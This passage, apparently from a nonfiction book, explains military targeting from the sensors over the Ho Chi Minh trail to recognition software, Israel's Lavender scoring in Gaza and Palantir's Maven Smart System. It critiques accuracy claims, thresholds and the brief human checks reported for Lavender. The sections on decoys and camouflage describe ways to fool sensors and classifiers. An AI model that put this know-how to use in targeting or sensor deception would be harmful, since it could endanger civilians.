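Sensor data was more useful for slower work. If a string of sensors beside a road went off just after sunset, analysts suspected a truck park nearby and had microphones dropped there. Someone then had to listen to the recordings, because radio interference could make an American air base or the Saigon police sound like enemy soldiers in the forest. Later, a detector for petrol engine ignition could alert an operator, who switched on a nearby microphone to check. When 44 of these detectors were tested in 1971, they agreed with the other sensors about 80 per cent of the time. They missed diesel engines and sometimes reacted to lightning.

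During the 1970–71 campaign, Task Force Alpha also sent target nominations to the Seventh Air Force every day, along with traffic predictions that increasingly shaped the strike schedule, according to a report by Project CHECO (2020), the Air Force's wartime history programme. The nominations combined sensor data with photographs, pilots' sightings and other intelligence. For a few months from November 1968, Task Force Alpha had directed some of the strike aircraft itself. The Seventh Air Force took that power back in 1969, partly because radio contact was poor and probably also because of a feeling, later expressed by one of its generals, that the "sensor business" was "trying to run the show".

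Despite the electronic sensors, most of the information still came from people looking out of aircraft. After the first campaign, the Seventh Air Force surveyed 159 gunship crew members, air controllers and staff officers. Of these, 56 per cent named visual reconnaissance as the main influence on their mission planning, and 27 per cent named the sensor network.

The sensors also covered only roads that the Americans had already found. In 1972, North Vietnamese tanks came all the way down the trail undetected and joined the invasion of the South. The sensors had worked much better in early 1968 around Khe Sanh, a besieged Marine base. Even the Marines, who had strongly opposed the barrier project, said so. Khe Sanh was a small area that the enemy had to approach, whereas the trail may have had 12,000 miles of roads and paths.

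### Wooden trucks and burning wrecks

The North Vietnamese learned to recognise aircraft planting sensors, which dived at a shallower angle than bombers and dropped objects that fell more slowly. They could then find and destroy the sensors, take another road, or play a recording of truck noise nearby. They hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool chemical sensors that detected people. They also built fake truck parks out of wood and canvas, and left them just visible enough to be spotted from the air.

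The Air Force's claims kept growing anyway. It reported about 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in 1970–71. But North Vietnam imported fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970, according to Nalty. General William Momyer, a former commander of the Seventh Air Force, later said the claims had at times been double the enemy's entire truck stock.

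Part of the gap may come from counting damaged trucks, since mechanics could repair a truck and a gunship could hit it again. The Air Force historian Eduard Mark compared imports only with trucks claimed as destroyed. He found a rough match, which he took as a reason to start from the claims, not as proof that they were right. The photographs are harder to reconcile with the claims. In the 1969–70 dry season, reconnaissance aircraft flew at dawn to places where crews had reported hitting trucks. In the first six weeks, they confirmed 7 of 103 reported kills. Some crews had probably given the wrong position, bad weather delayed some flights by a day or more, and the North Vietnamese dragged wrecks into the jungle. These are reasonable explanations for many of the 96 unconfirmed kills, but the Air Force did not lower its total.

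Colonel William Fairbrother, who commanded a special operations wing, defended his crews' figures by saying they counted a truck only if it exploded or burned. But the North Vietnamese sometimes put cans of fuel in wrecked trucks so that gunfire would set them alight. A crew following Fairbrother's rule could therefore count a truck that somebody else had already destroyed. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency cut pilots' claims by 75 per cent, but Air & Space Forces Magazine calls that discount arbitrary, and the true number probably cannot be recovered.

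Analysts had even less evidence when they estimated deaths. They estimated 20,723 for the first campaign, mostly by multiplying the number of bombs by the deaths each bomb was likely to have caused. Nalty calls this "metaphysics rather than mathematics".

### What today's sensors measure

Earlier versions of most of today's sensors were used over Laos. Today's sensors are far more sensitive, but each still records one physical property and can't detect anything that doesn't affect that property.

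An optical satellite records reflected sunlight. The best commercial pictures show about 30 centimetres of ground per pixel, so a 12-metre missile launcher is about 40 pixels long and a person is one or two. Cloud, darkness, a roof or thick trees can hide either. A satellite in low orbit passes over a place in minutes and may not get another good view for a day or more. A large group of satellites can photograph the place several times a day, but a launcher can still drive away between pictures.

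Infrared sensors that detect heat also work at night. Missile-warning satellites in distant orbits continuously monitor for the hot plume of a launch, but they can't detect a launcher while it is parked and cold. In 1971 an infrared camera over Laos found a cluster of hot engines, ground sensors confirmed it, and an apparently successful air strike followed. Such successes were rare, because rain, fog and even mist weakened the heat signal, and the camera missed truck parks that the Air Force later found by other means.

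Synthetic aperture radar works in darkness and through cloud. A satellite or aircraft sends out radio pulses and records the echoes from many points along its path, and a computer combines them as if they came from one very large antenna. The result looks like a grainy black-and-white photograph, but brightness shows how strongly a surface reflects radio waves. Metal corners appear bright, so a cheap metal reflector can imitate a vehicle. Moving vehicles often appear blurred or in the wrong place. A radar satellite can also image the same place again only when its orbit brings it back within range.

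Other satellites locate radio transmitters and radars. Several of them pick up the same signal and compare its arrival times. A difference of one microsecond means that the signal travelled 300 metres further to one satellite than to another. Each pair of satellites narrows the transmitter's position to a curve, and the curves from different pairs cross near it. The satellites cannot detect a unit that keeps its radios off or transmits only when none of them are overhead. In early 1970, aircraft over Laos used an older form of radio direction-finding to locate what seemed to be a headquarters of the unit that ran the trail. A B-52 raid caused a reported 87 secondary explosions and silenced the station.

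Moving-target radar detects the small change in frequency of an echo from something approaching or receding. From an aircraft, it can cover a wide area and refresh the picture within seconds or minutes, as long as the aircraft stays in the area. It usually shows a vehicle only as a dot, so a bus can look like a tank, and the dot disappears when the vehicle stops. Navy A-6 aircraft used such radar over Laos to follow trucks, then dropped flares so that other aircraft could see the targets.

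Drone video comes closest to what a human observer would see. A drone can film continuously for hours, but a camera zoomed in on one vehicle misses what happens a street away. The Air Force had the same trouble in 1972 when it tested telescopic television cameras on two jets over Laos. The lenses couldn't turn quickly enough to follow the winding roads, and vegetation blocked their view.

Ukraine has revived the use of microphones to find targets. In 2024 General James Hecker, then commander of US air forces in Europe, said it had put thousands of microphones and mobile phones on poles to listen for Russian attack drones. Software recognises the engine noise, and gun crews use the track from successive poles to decide where to wait. This resembles the old method of predicting a convoy's path, but is easier because the drones have a distinctive sound and tracking them doesn't require a mapped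 road. The microphones listen all the time, but only over a few kilometres, and wind or traffic can drown out an engine. The sound also arrives late, because it takes about 15 seconds to travel five kilometres, and a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers more than 700 metres in that time.

To find ground targets, Ukraine relies heavily on video from its own drones, combined with satellite images and other reports. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarises Bloomberg reporting in which anonymous sources said the United States also used Maven to help Ukrainian forces locate Russian equipment.

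### Teaching a program to draw boxes

Automatic target recognition is software that finds and labels military objects in images, video or radar data. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, lists it among the Pentagon uses of AI that its auditors examined. According to the report, Maven detects and identifies objects in imagery and video, and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time.

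To train a program to recognise vehicles, developers first need labelled examples. People go through thousands of pictures, draw a box around each vehicle and type in what it is. If they mistake a decoy for a launcher, the program will learn the mistake.

The developers then train the program, which is usually a neural network, a very long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers. It takes in a picture and produces boxes and labels, which at first are nonsense. A training program measures how far these are from the boxes and labels people supplied, and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this many times over the whole collection, except for some labelled pictures that the developers keep back for testing.

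When the network processes a new picture, it produces many candidate boxes, often several around the same object, each with a confidence score for each category. The software removes near-duplicates and shows the boxes that score above the threshold. They appear in yellow on Maven's map, where an analyst can confirm or correct the label. Developers may later use those corrections as training examples, which improves the program only if the analysts were right.

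The threshold has a large effect on what analysts see. Imagine a test with 100 launchers and 1,000 lorries, in which the program gives most launchers a high score but scores some lorries highly too:

| Threshold | Launchers flagged | Launchers missed | Lorries flagged | Share of flags that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 15 | 60 | 59% |
| 0.2 | 97 | 3 | 300 | 24% |

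The program is the same in all three rows. At 0.8 an analyst checks only 70 boxes, but 40 launchers never appear on the screen. At 0.2 almost every launcher appears, but so do 300 lorries. A force hunting for missiles that could destroy a city might accept the third row if it had enough analysts to check 397 boxes and they really checked them. Using that row would be reckless if anyone treated a box as sufficient reason to fire. In a real country, lorries outnumber launchers by far more than ten to one, so the last column would be much worse, as it was for the NSA's couriers.

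### What the 60 per cent figure means

According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, Maven's recognition software correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time in tests, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. These figures date from 2024.

The summary of the comparison does not give the number or type of objects, the sensor, the time the analysts had, the threshold or the false-alarm rate. The threshold matters because lowering it could raise the share of launchers the program finds in the invented test above from 60 to 97 per cent, without any improvement in recognition.

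The software can also search far more images. Suppose 1,000 images each contain one vehicle, and analysts have time to search only 100. At their measured rate, the analysts find 84 vehicles, while the program searches all 1,000 images and finds 600. An army with more images than its analysts can search could therefore reasonably prefer the program, despite its lower accuracy, and use the analysts to check what it finds.

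That check removes false alarms, but it can't recover vehicles that the program missed, and analysts can also fail to recognise some that it found. If they recognised 84 per cent of the 600 vehicles in the boxes, 504 would remain. The real number would probably be somewhat higher, because vehicles that are easy for the program to detect are often easy for people to recognise too. But it couldn't exceed 600 as long as the analysts looked only at the boxes.

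These figures are at least two years old, and the software has very likely improved. CSIS states that "by all accounts" the performance of the Maven Smart System has risen dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but it is referring to the whole platform and gives no recognition score. No comparable public test from 2025 or 2026 seems to exist. The 60 per cent figure and the general assurance of improvement are therefore both poor evidence about the software used against Iran in 2026.

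### Snow, forests and decoys

According to the same summary of Bloomberg's report, Maven's training pictures came disproportionately from deserts, and its success rate dropped elsewhere. Trained classifiers commonly have this weakness. In a desert, a tank is often a dark shape with a sharp shadow on pale, even ground, and a network that relies on that contrast may do well in every desert test. Snow can cover the tank's outline and soften its shadow, and white paint can reduce the contrast further. In a forest, branches may hide half of the tank. Adding labelled pictures of snow and forest should help, but an army may not have many from a country where it has not yet fought.

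Changing the sensor can make a target easier or harder to find. In a heat image, a running engine stands out against snow, but a tank that has stood cold overnight may barely show up. An average success rate hides these differences. A program that finds 80 per cent of tanks in sand and 20 per cent in snow would score 65 per cent on a test with three desert pictures for every winter one, and that score would not help a commander fighting in snow.

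Camouflage works because the software can only use what reaches the sensor. The North Vietnamese covered roads with trellises of vines and fresh branches, and also used potted plants. By 1973 a truck could drive the length of the trail under cover except when crossing streams. The Americans tried binoculars with filters that made camouflage cloth and some paints appear to pulsate against natural vegetation. These could pick out a soldier's uniform in smooth air, but they were useless in turbulence and could not detect camouflage made of living plants.

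Decoys exploit the opposite error. A network trained on the shape of launchers may give a good inflatable one a high score without malfunctioning. A second sensor can expose a decoy that gives off no heat or returns a weak radar echo, so a more careful opponent adds a heater and some metal. Combining sensors therefore makes deception more expensive, but an opponent may still benefit if a cheap decoy draws an expensive missile.

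### A correct label can still be the wrong target

Even a perfect recognition program would only identify what kind of object is in the picture, not whether attacking it is lawful. Under the law of war, a building can become a military objective because of how an army uses it, and lose that status when the use ends, without any change visible from above. A man correctly labelled as carrying a rifle may be a policeman, a farmer guarding animals or a soldier trying to surrender. Attacking an ambulance is normally forbidden, even if it is carrying wounded enemy fighters.

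Satellite images can contain clues to a building's use, but somebody has to look for them and keep the records up to date. The school that a US missile hit in Minab had stood inside the perimeter of a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

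The US embassy in Laos made part of the targeting decision in advance by declaring certain stretches of road free-fire zones for fighter aircraft. Inside such a zone, identifying a sound as a truck was nearly enough to make the truck a target. The sensors could not identify the driver or the cargo.

### How much of the search is automatic

Sensors in Laos already collected data around the clock and detected activity automatically. People then had to decide whether each activation came from a truck, a thunderstorm or a frog. Computers helped them track convoys and predict their positions, but officers nominated the targets and arranged the attacks.

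Recognition software now does much of the initial identification. It can label a shape as a launcher before anyone has seen the image, then follow the vehicle through video and update its position. Detecting an object does not nominate it as a target. Vetting, weapon choice and approval depend on information that these sensors don't supply, such as what a building is for and who is inside.

Assessment has become easier where a drone can stay overhead and film the wreck before anyone drags it away.

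## What happened when Israel's army scored the people of Gaza?

The NSA's slides do not show whether anyone was killed because of a score. In April 2024, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said that their army had used scores to choose whom to bomb in Gaza, during the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. *‘Lavender’*, Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, reported that a program of that name had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army denies that such a kill list exists.

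All six officers had served in the war and said they had personally worked with AI targeting, but only four of them spoke of the 37,000. Much of the detail about how little checking was done comes from one senior officer, whom Abraham calls B. The Guardian's coverage doesn't add a second group of witnesses, because +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the newspaper, according to Fortune (2024).

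### Three programs

Lavender rated people, while the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposed buildings and other fixed targets, a division that Sylvia (2025) also describes. "Where's Daddy?" tracked the phones of people already marked and alerted an officer when one of those people seemed to have gone home. Human Rights Watch (2024) confirmed that the army uses such a tool, but could not confirm how it works.

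+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* described the Gospel in November 2023, based on conversations with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They said it could generate targets almost automatically. They also sorted the army's targets into four groups: ordinary military targets (such as rocket launchers), tunnels, the homes of suspected militants, and "power targets" (tower blocks, banks, universities and government offices). Three of them said the army bombed power targets to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. A senior air force officer said every target was a legitimate military one. By the army's count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were power targets. A program may correctly report that Hamas has an office on the tenth floor of a tower, but a person still has to decide whether that justifies destroying the tower.

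*Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (OPB, 2023) reported the army's claim that the Gospel helped it find fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. Israel had already struck more than 22,000 targets when the report appeared in December, but that number is not evidence for the claim about casualties.

Officers pasted names from Lavender's lists into tracking software called "Where's Daddy?", which sent an alert when a person's phone reached the family home. An officer then marked the house for bombing. One source said he had once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen.

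### How a resident got a score

Lavender gave almost all of Gaza's roughly 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Its developers trained it on data about known militants. It learned which features those militants had in common and searched for the same features in everyone else, much as SKYNET had searched for couriers.

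The officers did not list the features Lavender used. The best clue is a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, until 2024. He explains how to build a "target machine" and gives examples of suspicious features, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. He doesn't name Lavender, so its developers may have used other features. If they did use these, the war would have made these signs much less reliable, because most of Gaza's people had to leave their homes and many lost or swapped their phones.

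In February 2023 the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, introduced as "Colonel Yoav", described in a lecture at Tel Aviv University a tool that rated people by how closely they resembled known militants. The unit had first used it in May 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology, and identifies the method as positive unlabelled learning.

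This is a way of training a classifier when nobody has a reliable list of innocent people. The developers have a list of people they believe to be militants and a much larger group whom nobody has assessed, most of them civilians but some of them militants the army hasn't found. In a common version, the program learns to tell the listed people from everyone else, and the developers then correct for the militants missing from the list:

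chance of being a militant = chance of being on the list ÷ share of all militants who are on the list

Suppose that 10 per cent of the residents with a certain pattern of phone use are on the list. If the list contains a fifth of all militants, about half of the people with that pattern are militants (0.10 ÷ 0.20), but if it contains half of all militants, only 20 per cent are (0.10 ÷ 0.50). The army could only estimate how many militants there were. The formula also works only if the listed militants are typical of the rest, and they probably weren't, as with SKYNET's seven couriers. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so the people it knew best were presumably more senior.

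Nobody has said whether Lavender's developers made this correction, or whether a score of 80 meant an 80 per cent probability. Human Rights Watch objects that the process relies heavily on "unsubstantiated guesswork". That criticism is harsh, because the technique is standard and can produce useful leads, but it is fair if nobody checks them.

### Rescue workers in the training data

The developers also had to decide who counted as a militant. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, applying it to employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and to civil defence workers, who fight fires and pull people out of collapsed buildings.

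The program has no definition of a militant apart from these labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of the 5,000 people labelled as operatives are rescue workers, who phone one another at all hours, talk to the police and travel towards explosions. After training, the program will also give high scores to rescue workers whom nobody labelled, and probably to ambulance drivers. With more data labelled the same way, the program would only learn the wrong pattern more exactly.

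Only one person described the training data, but B., who used the results, said that Lavender at times brought up "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". Both accounts are more credible because the two men saw different parts of the process.

B. linked these cases to periods when the army defined an operative more broadly. Officers set the threshold and lowered it when they ran out of people above it. B. recalled superiors shouting for more targets. The count therefore rose and fell with the threshold, and 37,000 was its peak. Nobody has published how many of these people the army attacked, though B. put the number killed in the thousands.

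### What "90 per cent correct" means

The army first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that about 90 per cent had been marked correctly. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining why it had marked someone or looking at the raw intelligence.

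The 90 per cent is an estimate of precision, the share of marked people who really are militants. SKYNET could not have come close to it, mainly because militants were a far larger share of Gaza's population than couriers were of Pakistan's. The figure is also believable. To reach it, Lavender would have had to mark wrongly only about one in 600 of the residents who were not militants. But a small share of a long list is still a lot of people:

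37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700 people

The size of the sample makes this number uncertain. If the staff checked 300 people and found that 270 had been marked correctly, the true precision was probably between 86 and 93 per cent, so between about 2,600 and 5,100 people would have been wrongly marked.

What the staff counted as correct matters more than that uncertainty. They presumably compared Lavender's choices with the army's other intelligence, and they used the army's definition of a militant. If that definition included rescue workers, a rescue worker marked by Lavender would have counted as a success. Abraham describes the result once as 90 per cent accuracy about "affiliation with Hamas" and once as meaning that 10 per cent of the people marked did not belong to its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government and employed civilians, so a list could be 90 per cent right about affiliation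 and much less accurate about who was a fighter.

The result also applied only to the threshold in use at the time. Suppose Lavender marks 20,000 people at that threshold, 90 per cent of them correctly. An officer then lowers the threshold, which adds 17,000 people with weaker scores, of whom 70 per cent are militants. The list now includes 7,100 people who are not militants, and its precision falls to 81 per cent, though the officer may well still quote the earlier figure of 90 per cent.

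### Twenty seconds

After the sample check, officers had to verify only that a suspected junior militant was a man. The army assumed that the military wings had no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said the check could be as simple as listening to a voice. He spent about 20 seconds on each target, checked dozens a day and felt that he contributed "zero added value".

The check could catch a woman using a militant's phone, but not his son or brother. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened because the marked man had given his phone to a relative or someone else. The sample check could easily have missed these mistakes, because an analyst who asked whether the marked man belonged to Hamas would have correctly answered yes, even if the bomb would kill a brother who now had the phone.

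A proper review of all 37,000 files, at half an hour each, would have taken 50 analysts about 46 eight-hour days. At 20 seconds each, the whole list takes 206 hours of work. One source defended the shortcut, saying that a junior militant wasn't worth an officer's time in a war and that he accepted the risk of attacking people by mistake. B. said he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Grief and anger do distort judgement, but officers under the same strain were also setting the threshold.

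The officers disagree about how long this lasted. One, E., said the army bombed junior suspects in large numbers only during the first week or two, and stopped mainly to save bombs. Other sources said the army approved Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and one said the tracking systems included everyone on those lists a few weeks later. The officers may have worked in different units or misremembered the dates. If E.'s dates are right, the mass bombing of junior suspects was nearly over before the army gave Lavender general approval, and the program played a much smaller part in the deaths than Abraham's article suggests.

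### The other people in the house

The officers said the army preferred to attack these men at home, usually at night, because they were easiest to find there. Hours could pass between the alert and the bombing. In one case, the target seemed to be at home at 8 p.m., but by the time the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., he had moved his family elsewhere. Two other families with children were in the building.

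Two sources said the army allowed its officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. B. remembered the limit falling from 15 to five after a week and then rising again. On several occasions the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for a senior commander. For comparison, General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the American-led war against Islamic State, said in 2021 that he had needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians, and that the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero.

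People set these limits, and they affected far more lives than Lavender's error rate did. If 100 strikes on homes each killed the limit of 15 bystanders, and Lavender had marked 90 of the 100 men correctly, 1,500 bystanders would die, along with ten men marked by mistake. A perfect version of Lavender would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and save 160 people, but 1,350 bystanders would still die. These figures are not an estimate of real deaths, because the limit was a maximum. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) records that Lavender has been labelled a "Crimes Against Humanity Machine", but much of the harm that critics have in mind depended on limits set by people.

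Software estimated how many civilians were in each house. It took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that seemed to have left. If half had left, a house of ten counted as five. But families usually leave or stay together, so the house was more likely to hold ten people or none, or 20 if relatives had moved in. Under a limit of five civilians, an officer could approve the strike in all three cases. The sources said that in earlier wars the army had watched homes to check such estimates, but now skipped this to save time.

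Human Rights Watch found related data in the source code of the army's evacuation website, where the army had apparently published it by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the army used the data, and warned that counting people by their phones is unreliable when there is no electricity to charge them.

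The officers said that for junior suspects, the army also dropped its usual check of who a strike had killed. They learned whether the building had been destroyed, but often not whether the man had been inside. Nobody was collecting the information needed to work out how often these strikes killed the intended person.

### The army's reply

The army disputes accounts of what Lavender does, but not that it exists. Its spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended the program on 7 April 2024, according to UPI (2024). In a statement reproduced in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the army described it as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It said that the database was not a list of people it could attack, that analysts must examine every target independently, and that it assesses the expected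 civilian harm for each strike separately. It also said that most of its bombs were precision-guided, and denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) published a longer explanation in June and was still updating it in 2026. According to the IDF, a trained analyst identifies a target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Someone's presence in Lavender cannot, by this account, be the only reason for treating him as a terrorist. The IDF also says that the tools reduce mistakes by giving analysts easier access to relevant information. They might well do so, because an analyst needs to know what informants, intercepts and captured documents have revealed about a suspect, and a good database can turn up evidence that he is not a militant.

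Much of the army's reply describes its rules, while the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be partly true if units ignored the rules. But the two sides contradict each other on what was authorised. The officers said their superiors approved the shortcuts, including a fixed number of civilian deaths for all junior militants. The army says its procedures require individual assessments and do not allow such decisions by category.

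In its April statement, the army said it does not use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This is hard to believe, because fourteen months earlier Colonel Yoav had described in a lecture a machine-learning tool for "finding new terrorists". Even if that tool was not Lavender, the denial covered every system the army had. The June explanation omits this denial and instead denies that the tools select targets by themselves. Colonel Yoav had also said in his lecture that people make the final decisions.

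RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the army's systems. Three records would settle much of the argument: the results of the sample check, the order that followed it, and the logs of how long officers kept each file open.

### What has come out since

Later reporting partly supports the officers' account. A Washington Post investigation, summarised by The Jerusalem Post, found that senior officers had argued about the quality of AI-gathered intelligence and whether the programs' recommendations received enough scrutiny. That doesn't confirm the 20-second figure, but such a dispute would be surprising if analysts were examining every suggestion as thoroughly as the army says.

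*Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, published by +972 Magazine in March 2025, reported that Unit 8200 was also training a large language model on intercepted Arabic conversations. Three Israeli security sources confirmed the project, and one put the training data at 100 billion words. Chaked Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, said in a public lecture in 2024 that existing models could handle the formal Arabic of newspapers but not the spoken dialects. He explained that the internet contains few transcripts of ordinary phone calls, while the unit had millions. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and +972 could not establish whether the army had started using it.

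This model would answer an officer's questions about one person, such as whether he had ever met someone else, whereas Lavender gave everyone a score. Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees working on the project as reservists, warned that such models often give answers that make no sense. Even an accurate answer could mislead. If an officer asked about a man whom Lavender had marked, the model might summarise the same intercepts that had raised his score, and the officer might mistake the summary for independent confirmation.

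The unit already used smaller models to transcribe and translate calls and to flag phrases. The London Review of Books describes soldiers doing some of the preparatory tagging in what their officers called "AI factories". Two sources told +972 that the army used such models in the West Bank to find Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation or a wish to attack Israelis. Those searches led to arrests rather than air strikes, and intelligence sources worried less about the models' accuracy than about how many people the army could now arrest.

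Some of this work depends on American companies. OpenAI refused Unit 8200 direct access to its language model, but according to +972 the army later bought access through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The next month, Microsoft cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft said it had reviewed its own business records and not the customer's data, so its decision is little evidence of how the army used the recordings to choose targets.

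### Which steps the software did

For a suspected junior militant, the officers and the army divide the nine steps between people and software in these ways:

| Step | The officers' account | The army's account |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Mass surveillance systems cover most residents | Technical sensors, informants, documents and open sources all contribute |
| Detect | Lavender picks people out of the population | Tools direct analysts to information likely to be relevant |
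| Identify | Lavender's score decides, above a threshold that officers set | An analyst decides and an authorised officer approves |
| Locate and track | "Where's Daddy?" and similar programs follow phones and send alerts | The published replies do not describe this step |
| Nominate and rank | Software produces the list, and officers feed it into the tracking system | An analyst proposes the target |
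| Vet | An officer checks for about 20 seconds that the target is male, and software estimates the civilians present | Staff examine the target and assess the expected civilian harm individually |
| Match a weapon | People follow a general rule: unguided bombs for junior suspects | People choose a suitable munition for each target |
| Approve and release | Officers authorise strikes under a general permission, and aircrews drop the bombs | An operational commander approves each strike |
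| Assess the result | The air force reports whether the building is destroyed, and often nobody checks who died | The army examines "exceptional incidents" |

Both accounts include human decisions at several steps. The army describes people deciding about one target at a time. In the officers' account, people made the most important decisions in advance, for thousands of targets at once, when they set the threshold, the number of civilians they were willing to kill and the type of bomb.

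## What does the Maven Smart System do, and what is left to people?

The Israeli officers pasted names from Lavender's lists into a separate tracking program and then marked houses for the air force to bomb. The US military's Maven Smart System puts most of this work on one screen, where a user can look at a detected vehicle, compare weapons, order the attack and watch the result. The Pentagon and Palantir, which built the system, have demonstrated parts of it in public, so its workflow is better documented than Lavender's, though mostly by people who sell or run it.

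### From drone video to a permanent programme

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 so that software could sort through drone video from the Middle East. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the purpose was to identify militant hideouts for possible attack. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took over and called the project "Tron" internally, after the 1982 film (Airwars, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026).

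People now use the name "Maven" for two things. Project Maven is the whole programme, including the recognition models that label vehicles in images. The Maven Smart System is the platform that shows those labels on a map with other intelligence. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite and map intelligence, produced the recognition models, while the Pentagon's digital and AI office paid for the platform and managed its text functions.

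A five-year contract in May 2024 extended the platform to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later it reportedly had more than 20,000 users. CSIS puts the current number at roughly 80,000, but it calculated that figure from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened the system to all its units, including the reserve, according to UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*.

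NATO bought the Maven Smart System in 2025, but Germany and France have not adopted it for their own forces. The head of Germany's cyber command ruled it out because he did not want a private company's employees to have access to a national military database. Palantir's Louis Mosley answers that customers keep full operational control and that neither the company nor the US government can switch the software off remotely, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*.

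On 9 March 2026, nine days after the war with Iran began, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg wrote that Maven would become a programme of record, a formally approved purchase with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. His memo also moved oversight of the whole platform to the digital and AI office. For the 2027 budget year, the Pentagon asked Congress for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related platform, the Joint Fires Network. Cameron Stanley, who heads the digital and AI office, said in September that the department was also finding uses for Maven in logistics, force readiness and budgeting, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*.

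### One launcher on the screen

Suppose the invented vehicle under the trees, which may be a missile launcher or a timber lorry, appears in Maven. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Katrina Manson's book on the project, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown a lot since. The data include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Maven's map also shows friendly forces and civilian populations. Before Maven, analysts sometimes had to compare printouts from terminals in different places because the sensors' data formats were incompatible. Several feeds may still repeat the same original report, in which case they don't confirm one another.

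The recognition software puts a yellow box around a vehicle, and a user confirms or corrects the label. Confusingly, the Pentagon calls this validation, the same word its targeting manual uses for the separate check on whether an attack is allowed. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) about an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared.

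The user then selects the vehicle as a target. In the demonstrations that CSIS describes, the choice of weapon comes next, with no sign of intelligence agencies vetting the target or a lawyer reviewing it. Staff may carry out these checks elsewhere in the platform or in a meeting, and a short public demonstration would naturally leave them out.

An algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack the launcher. The public descriptions don't give the weight of each criterion, such as time to strike or fuel, though the weights can decide the order. In the valley, the options might be these:

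| Option | Time to strike | Time it can wait nearby | Can it look at the vehicle first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket battery | 4 minutes | Not applicable | No |
| Fighter jet | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | Yes |
| Armed drone | 15 minutes | 3 hours | Yes |

The rocket battery comes first if speed is given the most weight, and the drone comes first if more weight is given to having another look at something that may be a lorry. Whoever set the weights made part of that decision before the vehicle appeared, and a busy officer may not ask why the rocket battery is at the top.

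The user picks an option, orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensor feeds. Stanley told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that this used to take eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right". Moving data by hand is slow, and a mistyped coordinate can kill the wrong people, but each transfer may also have given another person a chance to notice that something was wrong.

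### When approval also connects the weapon

A strike order in Maven could simply go to a crew, who read it and carry it out, so the software need not be able to fire a weapon. But Palantir's representatives have told the defence publisher Janes about a more direct connection. Rozouvan explains in *Special Report* that parts of Palantir's platform can be automated to the point where a person approves the target and the system makes the whole connection from the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on from a phone or tablet.

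In another example, the platform sends a message over Link 16, a military radio data network, directly to an aircraft's fire control computer. The pilot then only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. One person still approves the target and another fires, but the pilot may know little more about the target than the message contains.

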